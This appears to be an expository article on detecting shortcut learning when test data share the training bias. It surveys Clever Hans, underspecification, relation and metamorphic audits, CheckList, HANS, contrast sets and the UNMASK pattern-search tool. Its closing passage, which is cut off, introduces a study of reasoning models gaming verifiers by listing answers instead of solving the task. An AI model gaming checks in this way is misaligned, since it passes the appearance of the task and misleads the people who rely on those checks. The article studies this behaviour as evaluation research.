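# Detecting shortcut learning when the test data share the training bias

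## Why a held-out test can miss a shortcut

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model solves a task using a rule that its designers did not intend and that works only on data resembling the training data. For example, an image classifier may recognise cows by the grass around them, and a text classifier may rely on a single word. Developers usually test a trained model on held-out data, which they set aside at random before training. Because these examples come from the same collection as the training data, they contain the same accidental patterns, so a high score does not show whether the model learned the intended rule or a shortcut.

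The best-known case is Clever Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out answers to sums, dates and spelling questions with his hoof. In September 1904, a commission of experts found no trickery. In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported tests in which he showed the horse cards with numbers on them. Hans got 98% of 42 answers right when the questioner knew the number, and 8% of 49 when nobody present knew it. In tests with large blinders, he got 89% of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, and two of 35 when he could not. Pfungst found that questioners unintentionally jerked their heads slightly upwards when the taps reached the right number, and the horse then stopped. Pfungst could make the horse respond at will by making the movements on purpose.

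The questioner knew the answer in almost every ordinary show, so more shows would only have improved the horse's record. Tests that only partly blocked the horse's view also misled people. In an earlier series with smaller blinders, Pfungst could not tell in 39 of 108 tests whether the horse had seen the questioner, and the horse answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten counted such tests as tests without sight. Counted that way, the horse was right about half the time without seeing anyone, which made visual signals seem unnecessary. An animal or a model that depends on a signal can still pass a test that removes only part of that signal.

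The questioner's head jerk is a *cue*, a feature that correlates with the correct label in the data but is not what the task is about. The *core feature* is what the solver is meant to use, such as the numbers in a sum or the shape of an animal in a picture. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on a cue and works only while the cue correlates with the label. *Shared bias* means that the cue and the label are linked in the same way in the training and test data. A *conflicting case* is an example in which the cue points to the wrong label, such as a card whose number the questioner has misread.

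Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues introduced the term "shortcut learning" in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which brought together observations previously described under names such as "dataset bias" and "the Clever Hans effect". They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions no longer matched the classes. At least three rules would have passed the test on pictures with the same arrangement: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

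Held-out tests are designed to detect overfitting, where a model fits its training examples but fails on new ones from the same source. A model that relies on a shortcut passes such a test because the shortcut also works on new examples from that source. The shortcut fails only on data from a different source, which the usual held-out test doesn't include.

Researchers still disagree about the exact definition of a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) contrasts definitions based on generalisation with those based on robustness to small adversarial changes, and finds no unified formal definition. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines spurious correlations relative to the task, as any correlation between the target and a feature irrelevant to the intended solution, however strong. Some of these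 correlations exist in the world, since waterbirds do spend more time near water. Others arise from sampling, for example when only the photographer of the waterbirds signs the pictures. A larger and more representative sample would weaken the second kind but not the first.

### Two models with the same score

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment that is now the field's standard example. Most photographs show cows in green pasture and camels in desert, so a classifier can do well by telling green landscapes from beige ones.

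Suppose a test set holds 1,000 photographs of cows and camels. In 950 of them, the cows are on grass and the camels are on sand, and in the other 50 the backgrounds are swapped. Model A uses the animal's shape and is right on 95% of each group. Model B uses only the background, labeling every animal on grass a cow and every animal on sand a camel, so it is right on all of the first group and none of the second. Both models classify 950 photographs correctly.

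| Test | Model A (shape) | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 pictures, background agrees in 950 | 95% | 95% |
| The 50 conflicting cases | about 47 right | 0 right |
| Balanced data, background agrees in half | 95% | 50% |
| Data in which the background always agrees | 95% | 100% |
| Answers that change when someone swaps grass and sand | none | all |

When the cue matches the label in every held-out example, the test ranks a model that relies on the cue above one that doesn't. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) describes an experiment on misinformation detectors in which the cue matches the label in every training and validation example and contradicts it in every test example. A developer with only the validation set would see no sign of the shortcut.

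Real models tend to use both shape and background, which makes the ordinary score even less informative. A model that is right on 95% of the agreeing pictures and 80% of the conflicting ones has an overall accuracy of 94.25%, 0.75 points below Model A's. The sampling error of an accuracy near 95% on 1,000 pictures is about 0.7 points, so the cue's whole effect on the score could be mistaken for noise.

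Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018, *Recognition in Terra Incognita*) gave photographs of cows to a commercial recognition service. It labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For two photographs of cows by the sea, its five most confident labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow". To measure the problem, the researchers trained a classifier on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, whose backgrounds hardly change, at ten locations. It was wrong on 19% of pictures taken at the same locations on other days, and on 41% of pictures from nine new locations.

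The background alone may not explain that gap, because lighting and camera angles also change with location. When Beery and her co-authors cropped the pictures to the animal, the error rate fell to 8% at the old locations and 20% at the new ones, which was still more than twice as high. If they had tested only at the old locations, they would have seen only the lower error rate, with or without cropping.

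### Equal risk on one distribution

Suppose the training and test data both come from the same distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X and labels Y. The *risk* of a predictor f on P is its expected loss, R(f, P) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where ℓ measures how bad an answer is. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. A held-out test estimates R(f, P) with a typical error proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of test examples.

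If R(A, P) = R(B, P), a larger test set from P only estimates this shared risk more precisely. R(A, Q) and R(B, Q) can still differ under another distribution Q. With two classes, exactly one of A and B is right wherever they disagree, so equal risk under P means that each is right in half of those cases. In the example, they disagree on about 95 pictures, of which A alone gets about 47 conflicting ones right and B alone gets about as many agreeing ones right. A therefore does better than B under a distribution with relatively more of the first group, and worse under one with relatively more of the second.

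Drawing a hundred times more test data from P would raise the number of conflicting cases from 50 to 5,000, but both models would still score 95%. The extra cases would help only an evaluator who already suspected that the background was a shortcut and scored those pictures separately.

By the same arithmetic, a shortcut need not lead to failure. Model B's accuracy on any new collection equals the share of pictures in which the background agrees with the label. It does worse than Model A once that share drops below 95%, and worse than a coin toss once it drops below 50%. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) derives the same pattern for a simple classifier. There, a further condition must hold before the model uses a correlation in its training data, and another before that use causes failure on new data. Accuracy falls below chance only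 when the correlation changes sign. A deployed model can therefore rely on a shortcut for a long time without consequences.

One might hope that an algorithm clever enough could find the cue by studying the biased data more closely. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved that input-label pairs alone do not suffice. Their counterexample has two yes-or-no features and a label. In the pooled data the first feature matches the label 75% of the time and the second 85%, independently of each other once the label is fixed. Two different histories produce exactly this table:

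- The first feature is the core feature, with a steady 75% match. The second is a cue that matched the label 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other.
- The second feature is the core feature, with a steady 85% match. The first is a cue that matched 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other.

Pooling the halves removes the only difference between the two histories. Any algorithm given only the pooled data must treat them the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them.

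Lin and colleagues confirmed this with coloured pictures of handwritten digits. In one dataset the digit's shape was the core feature and its colour the cue, and in the other the roles were reversed. EIIL, a method designed to infer the hidden groups from a first model's behaviour, scored 67% on the first dataset's test and 18% on the second's, while ordinary training scored 15% and 80%. Each had a built-in tendency that happened to suit one of the datasets. Invariant risk minimization, Arjovsky and colleagues' method, scored 66% and 85%, but it was told which group each picture belonged to.

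Invariant risk minimization looks for an internal representation on which a single classifier is optimal in every group, or *environment*. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on pasture and 90% in another's, the best way to use the background differs between the countries, but the best way to use the animal's shape may be the same. Arjovsky and colleagues observed that the usual random shuffling of training and test data destroys information about how the data differ between groups. For example, the original collection behind MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, kept different writers apart, but MNIST mixes them.

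Separate environments help only if the cue's strength differs between them. If cows stood on grass 95% of the time in every country, country labels would not help. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) deliberately builds such a difference into its text data, but a difference does not guarantee success. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) sets up an artificial version of the cows and camels problem in which the background matches the animal 95%, 97% and 99% of the time in three environments. It warns that methods that rely on separate environments may still accept a solution that uses the background.

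### Underspecification

Equal risk matters mainly because training does not always lead to the same predictor, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can return many predictors with nearly the same held-out performance. The predictor it returns then depends on seemingly unimportant choices, such as the random seed that sets the model's starting values.

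A textbook model of epidemics illustrates the mechanism. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate that depends on how fast the disease spreads minus how fast people recover. Many combinations of these two rates give the same growth rate and fit the early case counts equally well. D'Amour and colleagues found that such combinations can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, using the same data and settings but different random seeds. On the ordinary test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test set was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated photographs.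 For changes in brightness, however, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

Those figures show hidden differences between models with equal test scores, but they don't show a shortcut, because pixelation is not a cue. In a second experiment, which comes closer to showing one, the team trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to rate how similar two sentences are, varying only the random seeds. To measure the use of gender as a cue, they compared the ratings for pairs such as "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with the ratings for the same pairs when "a man" replaced "a woman". They did this for many professions and correlated the differences with the actual share of women in each. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions, while performance on the ordinary test stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. In a task about which noun a pronoun refers to, the corresponding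 correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, while accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from structural failure, where the best possible predictor on the biased data has to use the cue. If the background agreed with the label in 97% of the cow and camel pictures, Model B would have higher held-out accuracy than Model A, so selecting on that measure would always pick B. At 95% the two tie, and the choice between them is left to chance. A test that finds no shortcut in one model then does not carry over to the next model trained the same way, so auditors need to test each retrained version.

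### What a detection method has to add

Since the biased sample cannot separate the cue from the core feature, every detection method must bring in something from outside it. There are five main sources:

- A person states a relation that the outputs must obey, as in the behavioural test suites that researchers write for text classifiers.
- A person names an attribute, such as the background, and records it for each example, so that an examiner can compare accuracy on agreeing and conflicting cases.
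- An examiner restricts the input to a part that should not suffice, for instance by asking a question about a picture without showing the picture; this is a *partial-input test*.
- A person reads an explanation of the model's answer, such as a map of the pixels that contributed most to it, and judges whether those pixels ought to matter.
- Someone collects new data in which the link between cue and label is weaker, absent or reversed.

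Researchers can also build conflicting cases deliberately. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a study of robots that follow spoken or written instructions, uses a test that pairs the instruction for one task with the visual cue that accompanied another task in training.

Some of these methods measure whether a model *encodes* a cue, and others measure whether it *relies* on the cue. A model encodes a cue if an examiner can read the cue from the model's internal state, for example by training a small second classifier on it. A model relies on a cue if changing the cue changes the model's output. Model A might encode the background well enough for an examiner to tell grass from sand every time, yet never change an answer when the background changes. Evidence of encoding therefore shows only that a shortcut is possible. To show reliance, someone has to change the cue and look at the output,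 as Pfungst did with the blinders.

### Relations and violation rates

A *relation* is a statement by a person of how outputs must behave when inputs change, or how several outputs must fit together. Write f(x) for the model's answer to an input x, s(x) for the score it gives to a particular class, and T(x) for the input after a change that the person has specified. Three kinds of relation cover most of the tests:

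- An *invariance relation* requires the answer to stay the same: f(T(x)) = f(x). Swapping grass for sand must not turn a cow into a camel.
- A *directional relation* allows the output to move only one way, for example s(T(x)) ≥ s(x). Taking away a bush that hides half of a cow must not lower the score for "cow".
- A *dependence relation* requires the answer to change, or accuracy to fall, when T removes the evidence. After someone paints the animal out of the picture, a classifier of animals should do no better than guess.

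Other relations constrain several answers about the same unedited input. For instance, if a model labels a picture "cow", it must not also label it "not a mammal".

A *relation audit*, also called a constraint-based audit, tests a model against such statements. Its basic measure is the *violation rate*, the fraction of tested inputs, or groups of inputs, on which the model breaks the relation. For the background swap, Model A has a violation rate of 0 and Model B a rate of 1. The audit can use the original 1,000 biased pictures, and for the swap it does not need their labels. It works just as well when background and label agree in every picture, even though there are then no conflicting cases to count.

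A violation rate of 0 on one relation is weak evidence by itself, because a model that answers "cow" to every picture passes the background swap. The dependence relation checks for a different error. With the animals painted out and the backgrounds left in place, Model A's score drops to about 50%, while Model B still scores 95%.

Swapping the background can also leave ragged edges around the animal, which may change a model's answer even if the model doesn't rely on the background. Replacing one meadow with another is a control for this, since it leaves similar edges but keeps the cue. Only answer changes beyond the rate seen in this control count as evidence that the model relies on the background.

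Choosing the relation requires human judgement about the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives the example of sorting birds by habitat, where the background is relevant and the bird's features are the distraction. The relation also tests only for the cue its designer thought of. If the photographer of the cows had signed every picture in a corner, and the background swap left the signature in place, a model that relied on the signature would pass the test with no violations.

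## Text classifiers tested with relations that people wrote

Relation audits grew out of software testing, where engineers often can't tell whether an output is correct. In *Metamorphic Testing* (a 1998 report that went online in 2020), Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed comparing outputs with each other. Take a program that finds the shortest route between two towns on a large map of two-way roads. Nobody can check its answer by hand, but the shortest route from A to B must be as long as the shortest route from B to A. If the program gives two different lengths, the engineer can tell that it has a fault without knowing the right length. Chen and colleagues built each new test from one that the program had apparently passed, and noted that the method generally requires knowledge of the problem.

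The method suits text classifiers because labeling new text is expensive, while relations between texts are easy to state. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) collects 191 relations from earlier work and applies 36 of them to three large language models on four tasks, using 561,297 groups of related inputs. In *LLMORPH*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) describe the tool for such tests and identify the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. Isomorphic perturbation testing uses the same idea to check reasoning models.

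A broken relation shows an error, but the error may not come from a shortcut. For example, if a spelling mistake changes a model's answer, the tester learns that the model is fragile but learns nothing about the cues it uses.

### CheckList and the commercial sentiment systems

Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues turned the testing of relations into a routine for language models in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which introduced a method and tool called CheckList. The tester begins with a list of capabilities that the task requires. For sentiment analysis, which sorts texts into positive, negative and neutral, these include knowing the vocabulary, handling negation and ignoring irrelevant names. For each capability, the tester writes up to three types of test:

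- A minimum functionality test consists of simple sentences whose labels the tester knows, such as "I didn't love the food", which is negative.
- An invariance test checks an invariance relation, for example by putting one city's name in place of another's.
- A directional test checks a directional relation. Adding "I hate you" to a tweet must not make its sentiment more positive, and CheckList allows a tolerance of 0.1 on the model's score.

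Testers can generate many tests from a template, which is a pattern such as "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]" with a list of words for each blank. Four negations, ten verbs and 25 nouns give 1,000 sentences. A language model can suggest more words, and the tester picks the suitable ones. Each test gives a failure rate, which for the invariance and directional tests is the violation rate of the relation.

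Ribeiro and colleagues ran the tests on the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold in 2020. Swapping place names in tweets about airlines changed the answer in 7.0% of cases for Microsoft, 20.8% for Google and 14.8% for Amazon. Adding a negative phrase made the score more positive in 0.8%, 34.6% and 5.0% of cases, respectively. The services failed on 100%, 90.4% and 100% of sentences in which the writer expected something bad and then denied it at the end.

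The place-name result is the clearest sign of a shortcut, because changing the place changed the answer. The failures on negation are harder to interpret. They could come from a model that only counts pleasant and unpleasant words, or from one that had seen too few negated sentences to learn what they mean.

In a session of about five hours, CheckList also helped the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service find bugs that its earlier, extensive testing had missed. In a second study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it. However, Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) observed in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* that the types of test are still fixed in advance.

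### HANS and the word-overlap rule

A tester who suspects a particular shortcut can build conflicting cases for it. Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen did this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) for natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers had already found that classifiers could often guess the label from the hypothesis alone. McCoy and colleagues suspected that classifiers also answered "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occurred in the premise.

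That rule fails on the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". But such pairs are rare in MNLI, a standard collection with about 393,000 training pairs. Among the training pairs with complete word overlap, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 that fit the rule and 261 that broke it. At that rate, a held-out sample of 10,000 MNLI pairs would contain about seven that break the rule, too few to affect the score noticeably.

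The HANS test set has 30,000 pairs generated from 30 templates. It covers the overlap rule and two narrower versions of it. In the subsequence version, the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, so "The doctor near the actor danced" seems to entail "The actor danced". In the constituent version, that stretch is also a complete grammatical unit, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" seems to entail "The artist slept". Each rule gives the right answer for only half of its pairs.

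McCoy and colleagues tested four models, including BERT, that did well on MNLI. On HANS, the models were nearly always right where the rule worked, but in most categories where it failed they were right less than 10% of the time. The models did much better when the researchers added pairs made from the HANS templates to the training data, so MNLI's lack of examples that contradict the rule was at least part of the cause.

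The result still holds for BERT. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, retrained it three times on MNLI, together with RoBERTa, a model of similar design with more extensive pretraining. BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI's own test pairs. On HANS, where guessing gives 50%, the averages were as follows:

| HANS pairs | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed, so the rule works | above 97% | above 97% |
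| Not entailed, word overlap | 9.5% | 80.5% |
| Not entailed, subsequence | 1.4% | 30.2% |
| Not entailed, constituent | 5.3% | 40.7% |
| All pairs | 52.4% | 74.5% |

RoBERTa mostly no longer follows the broad rule, but it still fails on most pairs that break the narrower ones. Across BERT's three runs, the word-overlap score had a standard deviation of 9.8 points, which is larger than the average score. As with the retrained models of D'Amour and colleagues, the random seed had a large effect that the ordinary test did not show.

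### Contrast sets and minimal pairs

HANS tests a single hypothesis in artificial sentences. Matt Gardner and colleagues took a broader approach in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020). They asked experts, mostly the people who had created the datasets, to make small edits to real test examples. The edits usually changed the correct label, so a contrast set tests a dependence relation. For instance, an edit could turn a favourable film review into an unfavourable one while leaving most of the text alone.

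The researchers did this for ten datasets. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the edited versions, and it got both versions right in 77.8% of cases. The largest drop was about 25 points. The researchers did not need to name a cue beforehand, because any feature the edit left unchanged would point to the wrong label. For the same reason, a low score doesn't show which cue the model relied on.

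Recent language models show why a test needs both the original and an altered version of each example. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied questions such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. A model may answer "drive" because it takes this into account, or because it favours the more cautious option. If the person only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, the correct answer changes to "walk", but a model that favours the cautious option would still answer "drive".

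Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of this kind. They measured how often a model chose the demanding option when the hidden requirement applied, p_A, and when it did not, p_R. The difference S = p_A − p_R is 1 for a model that follows the requirement perfectly and 0 for one that ignores it. Claude Opus 4.6 had a p_A of 1.00 and a p_R of 0.18, so its S was 0.82. GPT-5.4 had a p_A of 0.92 and a p_R of 0.31, and human raters had 0.96 and 0.10. All ten models had a higher p_A than S, and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first by p_A but fourth by S.

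### UNMASK: automating the search

In all these tests, people chose the edits or the suspected rule. Ravuru and Srivastava published UNMASK in August 2026 to automate that choice. Their program gives the language model GPT-4o batches of 40 training texts without their labels, and GPT-4o proposes surface patterns that recur in the texts but that the task should not require. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns "true" or "false" for any text. For example, one line returns "true" if the hypothesis contains any of 21 words such as "never", "no" or "don't". A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches the description of the pattern.

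For MNLI this produced 625 candidate patterns, of which 172 remained after faulty and duplicate ones were removed. The program ran these on 5,000 training pairs, using 70% for discovery and 30% for replication. In each part it computed an odds ratio, the odds of a label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. It kept patterns that had an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and a statistically significant link to the label in both parts. For negation in the hypothesis and the label "contradiction", the odds ratio was 2.86. The second part comes from the same biased data, so replication rules out coincidences but does not show whether a pattern is harmful elsewhere.

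The ten highest-scoring patterns went on to a screen for reliance. If y is the label that goes with a pattern, the program compares two rates:

- r_present is how often the model answers y when the pattern is present and the true label is not y.
- r_absent is how often it answers y when the pattern is absent.

A model that relies on negation will label too many negated hypotheses as contradictions, so r_present will be higher. All ten patterns passed this screen for both BERT and RoBERTa.

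The higher rate could still have another cause, such as a topic that often occurs with negation. GPT-4o therefore rewrites texts to remove the pattern while preserving the label. The program runs the expression again to confirm that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the rewritten text without access to the original label. The edits test an invariance relation. UNMASK counts a pattern as a shortcut if removing it lowers the model's probability for y by more than three percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

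By this standard, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. The largest effect came from having more than two words in common. Removing this pattern cut BERT's probability for "entailment" by 15.0 points. Negation in the hypothesis had an effect of 7.9 points. The program thus found the shortcut behind HANS and the known negation cue without anyone naming them. One run cost about $9.50 in language model fees.

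Ravuru and Srivastava then retrained BERT to rely less on these patterns, and its best score on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0%. They had not used HANS in the search, so the improvement supports the claim that the patterns mattered.

The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, combines "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that neither model uses it. But removing it lowered the probability by 7.4 points, more than removing either of two patterns that counted as shortcuts in BERT. The test had only 27 usable texts and, by their own calculation, about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it leaves open whether the models use the pattern.

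#### How much conflict the search needs

UNMASK does not need an unbiased test set, but its screen needs training examples that conflict with the pattern. MNLI has plenty for negation, since 47% of the pairs with a negated hypothesis are not contradictions. If every pair with a negated hypothesis were a contradiction, there would be no examples to count for r_present, and the pattern could not pass to the editing stage. A model may also have memorised the conflicting examples it saw in training, which would hide its reliance on the cue.

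UNMASK's optional filter makes this worse for very strong cues. At the published setting, it discards any pattern that occurs in more than 90% of the texts with a given label, on the assumption that the pattern is part of what the label means. The pattern of more than two shared words, which had the largest effect, narrowly passed the filter at 88.5%. The filter would have discarded a cue as common as the grass behind the cows, which is present in 95% of the pictures. A person who already suspects such a cue can still test it with edits.

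The code format also prevents the program from finding topic, style and other properties that a short expression cannot capture. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the program found words for six of the eight identity groups that human annotators had marked, but missed "male" and "female". In RewardBench2, a set of answers that people preferred or rejected, it found that preferred mathematics answers were much more likely to offer help "step by step", with an odds ratio of 22.7. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test a model on RewardBench2, so this result describes the data and does not show whether a model relies on the pattern.

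### A length cue that the 80/20 split hid

New data can expose a shortcut without any relation or list of patterns, as a July 2026 study of fake news and sarcasm illustrates. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, on 80% of Ax-to-Grind, a collection of 10,083 Urdu news articles. The collection's fake articles averaged 117 words and its real ones 35, because real breaking news tends to arrive as short agency reports. The model was right 92.9% of the time on the other 20% of the articles, where the same difference in length held.

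He then applied the model to Notri-Fact, another Urdu collection, in which real and fake articles both average about 160 to 170 words. The model labeled 13,350 of the 13,388 articles (99.7%) fake, although only half were, so its accuracy was 50.1%. A model trained on Notri-Fact and tested on Ax-to-Grind had an accuracy of 77.3%. Haroon also reports a macro F1 (an average of scores for the two classes) of 0.005 for the failed transfer. That figure cannot be correct, since a model that labels nearly everything fake on balanced data gets about 0.33.

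Length is a plausible explanation, because every Notri-Fact article is long by the standards of Ax-to-Grind. But the two collections also differ in topics and sources, and Haroon's check does not separate these causes. When he cut all Ax-to-Grind articles to 50 words and retrained the model, its score dropped by only 0.7 points. The words alone evidently carry much of the signal, but the cut also left part of the length cue in place, since real articles averaged 35 words and many fake ones now had exactly 50. A relation audit could isolate length by giving the original model longer and shorter versions of the same article and counting how often its answer changed.

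His English results suggest a different cue. In the ISOT collection, all real articles come from the news agency Reuters, and even simple word statistics separate real from fake perfectly. The average lengths are similar, at 395 and 429 words. XLM-RoBERTa also scored 100% on ISOT, but only 50.1% on another English collection. Haroon suggests that the model had learned to recognise Reuters.

A sarcasm classifier trained on forum posts was right 64.0% of the time on tweets, compared with 78.7% on other forum posts. The study reports that performance collapsed when the model was trained on tweets and tested on forum posts, but also that a technical error prevented this experiment, so that result is not usable as evidence.

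### Who decides which correlations are spurious

People can disagree about which relations a model should obey. Few would object to the rule that changing a director's name must not change the sentiment a model predicts for a review. But the word "excellent" correlates with positive reviews, as a director's name can, and nobody has shown by statistics alone that the word is a core feature and the name a shortcut cue.

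In *Competency Problems* (2021), Gardner, William Merrill and colleagues argued that in tasks that require real language understanding, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. Even "amazing" can occur in a negative review, after "not" or in a sarcastic remark. They call a task a *competency problem* if no feature by itself gives any information about the label. If such a task has three equally common labels, each should have a probability of one third whichever word is present.

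This leads to a simple test. Suppose a word occurs in n examples and a share p̂ of them have a certain label, whose expected share is p₀. The test statistic is

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

If a word occurs in 600 inference pairs and 40% of them are contradictions, z is about 3.5, a value that would rarely occur by chance. If the word occurs in 6,000 pairs with the same share of contradictions, z is about 11. A slight habit among the people who write the examples therefore becomes easier to detect as the dataset grows, and Gardner and colleagues concluded that large datasets will increasingly depart from the ideal. This criterion also removes the need to judge words one at a time.

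Jacob Eisenstein replied in *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) that a feature can correlate with the label without affecting it, or affect it without correlating with it. Suppose, for example, that reviewers write "good" and "bad" equally often and put "not" before each word 10% of the time, and that most reviews that mention Spielberg happen to be positive.

| Word | Share of positive reviews among those with the word | Does changing the word change the correct label? |
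|---|---|---|
| good | 90% | yes |
| not | 50% | yes |
| Spielberg | well above 50% | no |

The competency criterion flags both "good" and "Spielberg" because each correlates with the label, but it doesn't flag "not". Of these three words, only "Spielberg" is irrelevant to the task, and a model that ignored "not" would make serious mistakes. "Good" would be uninformative only if reviewers negated it half the time, which people don't do. Eisenstein concluded that nearly every word will correlate with the label to some degree, so finding the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the subject.

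His argument is the better guide to choosing relations, because a relation is a claim about how changing the input affects the correct label. But Gardner and colleagues are right that no single word should determine the label. A model that answers "positive" whenever the input contains "good" is using a relevant word, but it gets "not good" wrong. Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, using an argument from earlier work that such a word can be necessary for the label without being sufficient.

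Automatic methods have tried to identify shortcuts from data. Wang and colleagues compared the words that mattered most to a model on different datasets and flagged those that mattered on only one as possible shortcuts. This also flagged legitimate words such as "delicious", which is useful in restaurant reviews but not in film reviews. Haraguchi and colleagues counted a pattern as a shortcut if it worked on the original data and the model did worse than usual on outside data containing it.

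The same kind of word can count as a shortcut under one of these criteria but not under another. Haraguchi and colleagues classified "worst" as a shortcut. In their test, a model trained on tweets called 97.5% of Amazon reviews containing the word negative, and it scored 25.4 points lower on those reviews than it did overall. They noted that neutral reviews often mix praise and complaint, and the model seemed to respond to only one of the two. When Ravuru and Srivastava removed sentiment words from film reviews while preserving the sentiment, BERT's answers hardly changed. None of the 13 patterns they could test counted as a shortcut, and they regard such words as part of what the task measures. Their data had no neutral class, which may explain much of the difference.

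Insults raise the same question. On CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava list derogatory words such as "idiot" among the spurious patterns. Removing them lowered BERT's probability for "toxic" by 66.8 points, the largest effect of all. Yet many people would say that insults are a large part of what makes a comment toxic. UNMASK instructs GPT-4o to exclude patterns that are essential to the task, so the method still depends on a human judgement about the task, as worded in the prompt and interpreted by GPT-4o. With a written relation, others can at least see that judgement and dispute it.

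### When the edit changes the label

Even an uncontroversial relation can raise a false alarm if the edit goes wrong. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model relies on "never" as a cue for contradiction. The premise "Last year the shop opened on one Sunday" and the hypothesis "The shop never opened on a Sunday last year" are labelled "contradiction". To remove the cue, the auditor replaces "never" with "rarely", but the premise supports the new hypothesis, "The shop rarely opened on a Sunday last year".

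With such edits, the audit would rank a worse model above a better one. It records a violation when a model that interprets both sentences correctly changes its answer from "contradiction" to "entailment", but it passes a model that answers "contradiction" to everything.

This softening of "never" to "rarely" occurred in UNMASK's own edits. A human reviewer checked 100 rewritten texts that Qwen3-32B had accepted. The original label still applied to 49 of 50 online comments and 45 of 50 inference pairs, or to all 50 pairs if five borderline cases are counted.

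Even a few bad edits can make a perfect classifier count as relying on a shortcut by UNMASK's standard. Suppose 8 of 78 edits change the correct label, and the classifier's probability for the old label drops from 1 to 0 in those cases and stays at 1 in the others. The average drop is about 10 points, with a p-value of about 0.004. The borderline edits probably have a weaker effect than this. RoBERTa was tested on the same edited texts as BERT, and its answers did not change significantly for three of the patterns. This is some evidence that faulty edits did not cause BERT's drops on those patterns, because they should have affected RoBERTa too.

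Automatically chosen synonyms cause similar problems. Wang and colleagues identified "bread" as a shortcut partly because a model's answer changed when they replaced it with "loaf". The edited review included a phrase about keeping "loaf I made fresh", which is not normal English, so the model may have reacted to the odd wording. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* describes false positives as a major challenge that is difficult to eliminate completely because language is ambiguous.

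An auditor can estimate the size of the problem. Let e be the share of edits that change the correct label, r the model's violation rate on the valid edits, and c the rate at which its answer changes on the faulty ones. The audit then measures

v = (1 − e)r + ec.

For a perfect model, r is 0 and c is 1, so v equals e. If 10% of the edits are faulty, a perfect model would have a measured violation rate of 10%.

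Careful checking by people lowers e but takes a lot of work. Li and colleagues had five raters judge every version of 141 candidate scenarios and kept 100. They required at least four of the five to agree on the right action, and two other reviewers to confirm that only the intended fact had changed. In one of their tests, a language model was a poor substitute for human checkers. When they told it about the hidden requirement and asked it to grade answers to questions where the requirement no longer applied, it marked nearly every correct answer as wrong.

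## Reasoning models that list the answers instead of finding the rule

Editing a text can accidentally change its correct label, but a program can change a logic puzzle in ways that provably preserve the correct answer, so a relation audit on such puzzles can be exact. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports such an audit of reasoning models, which are language models that write out a chain of thought before they answer.

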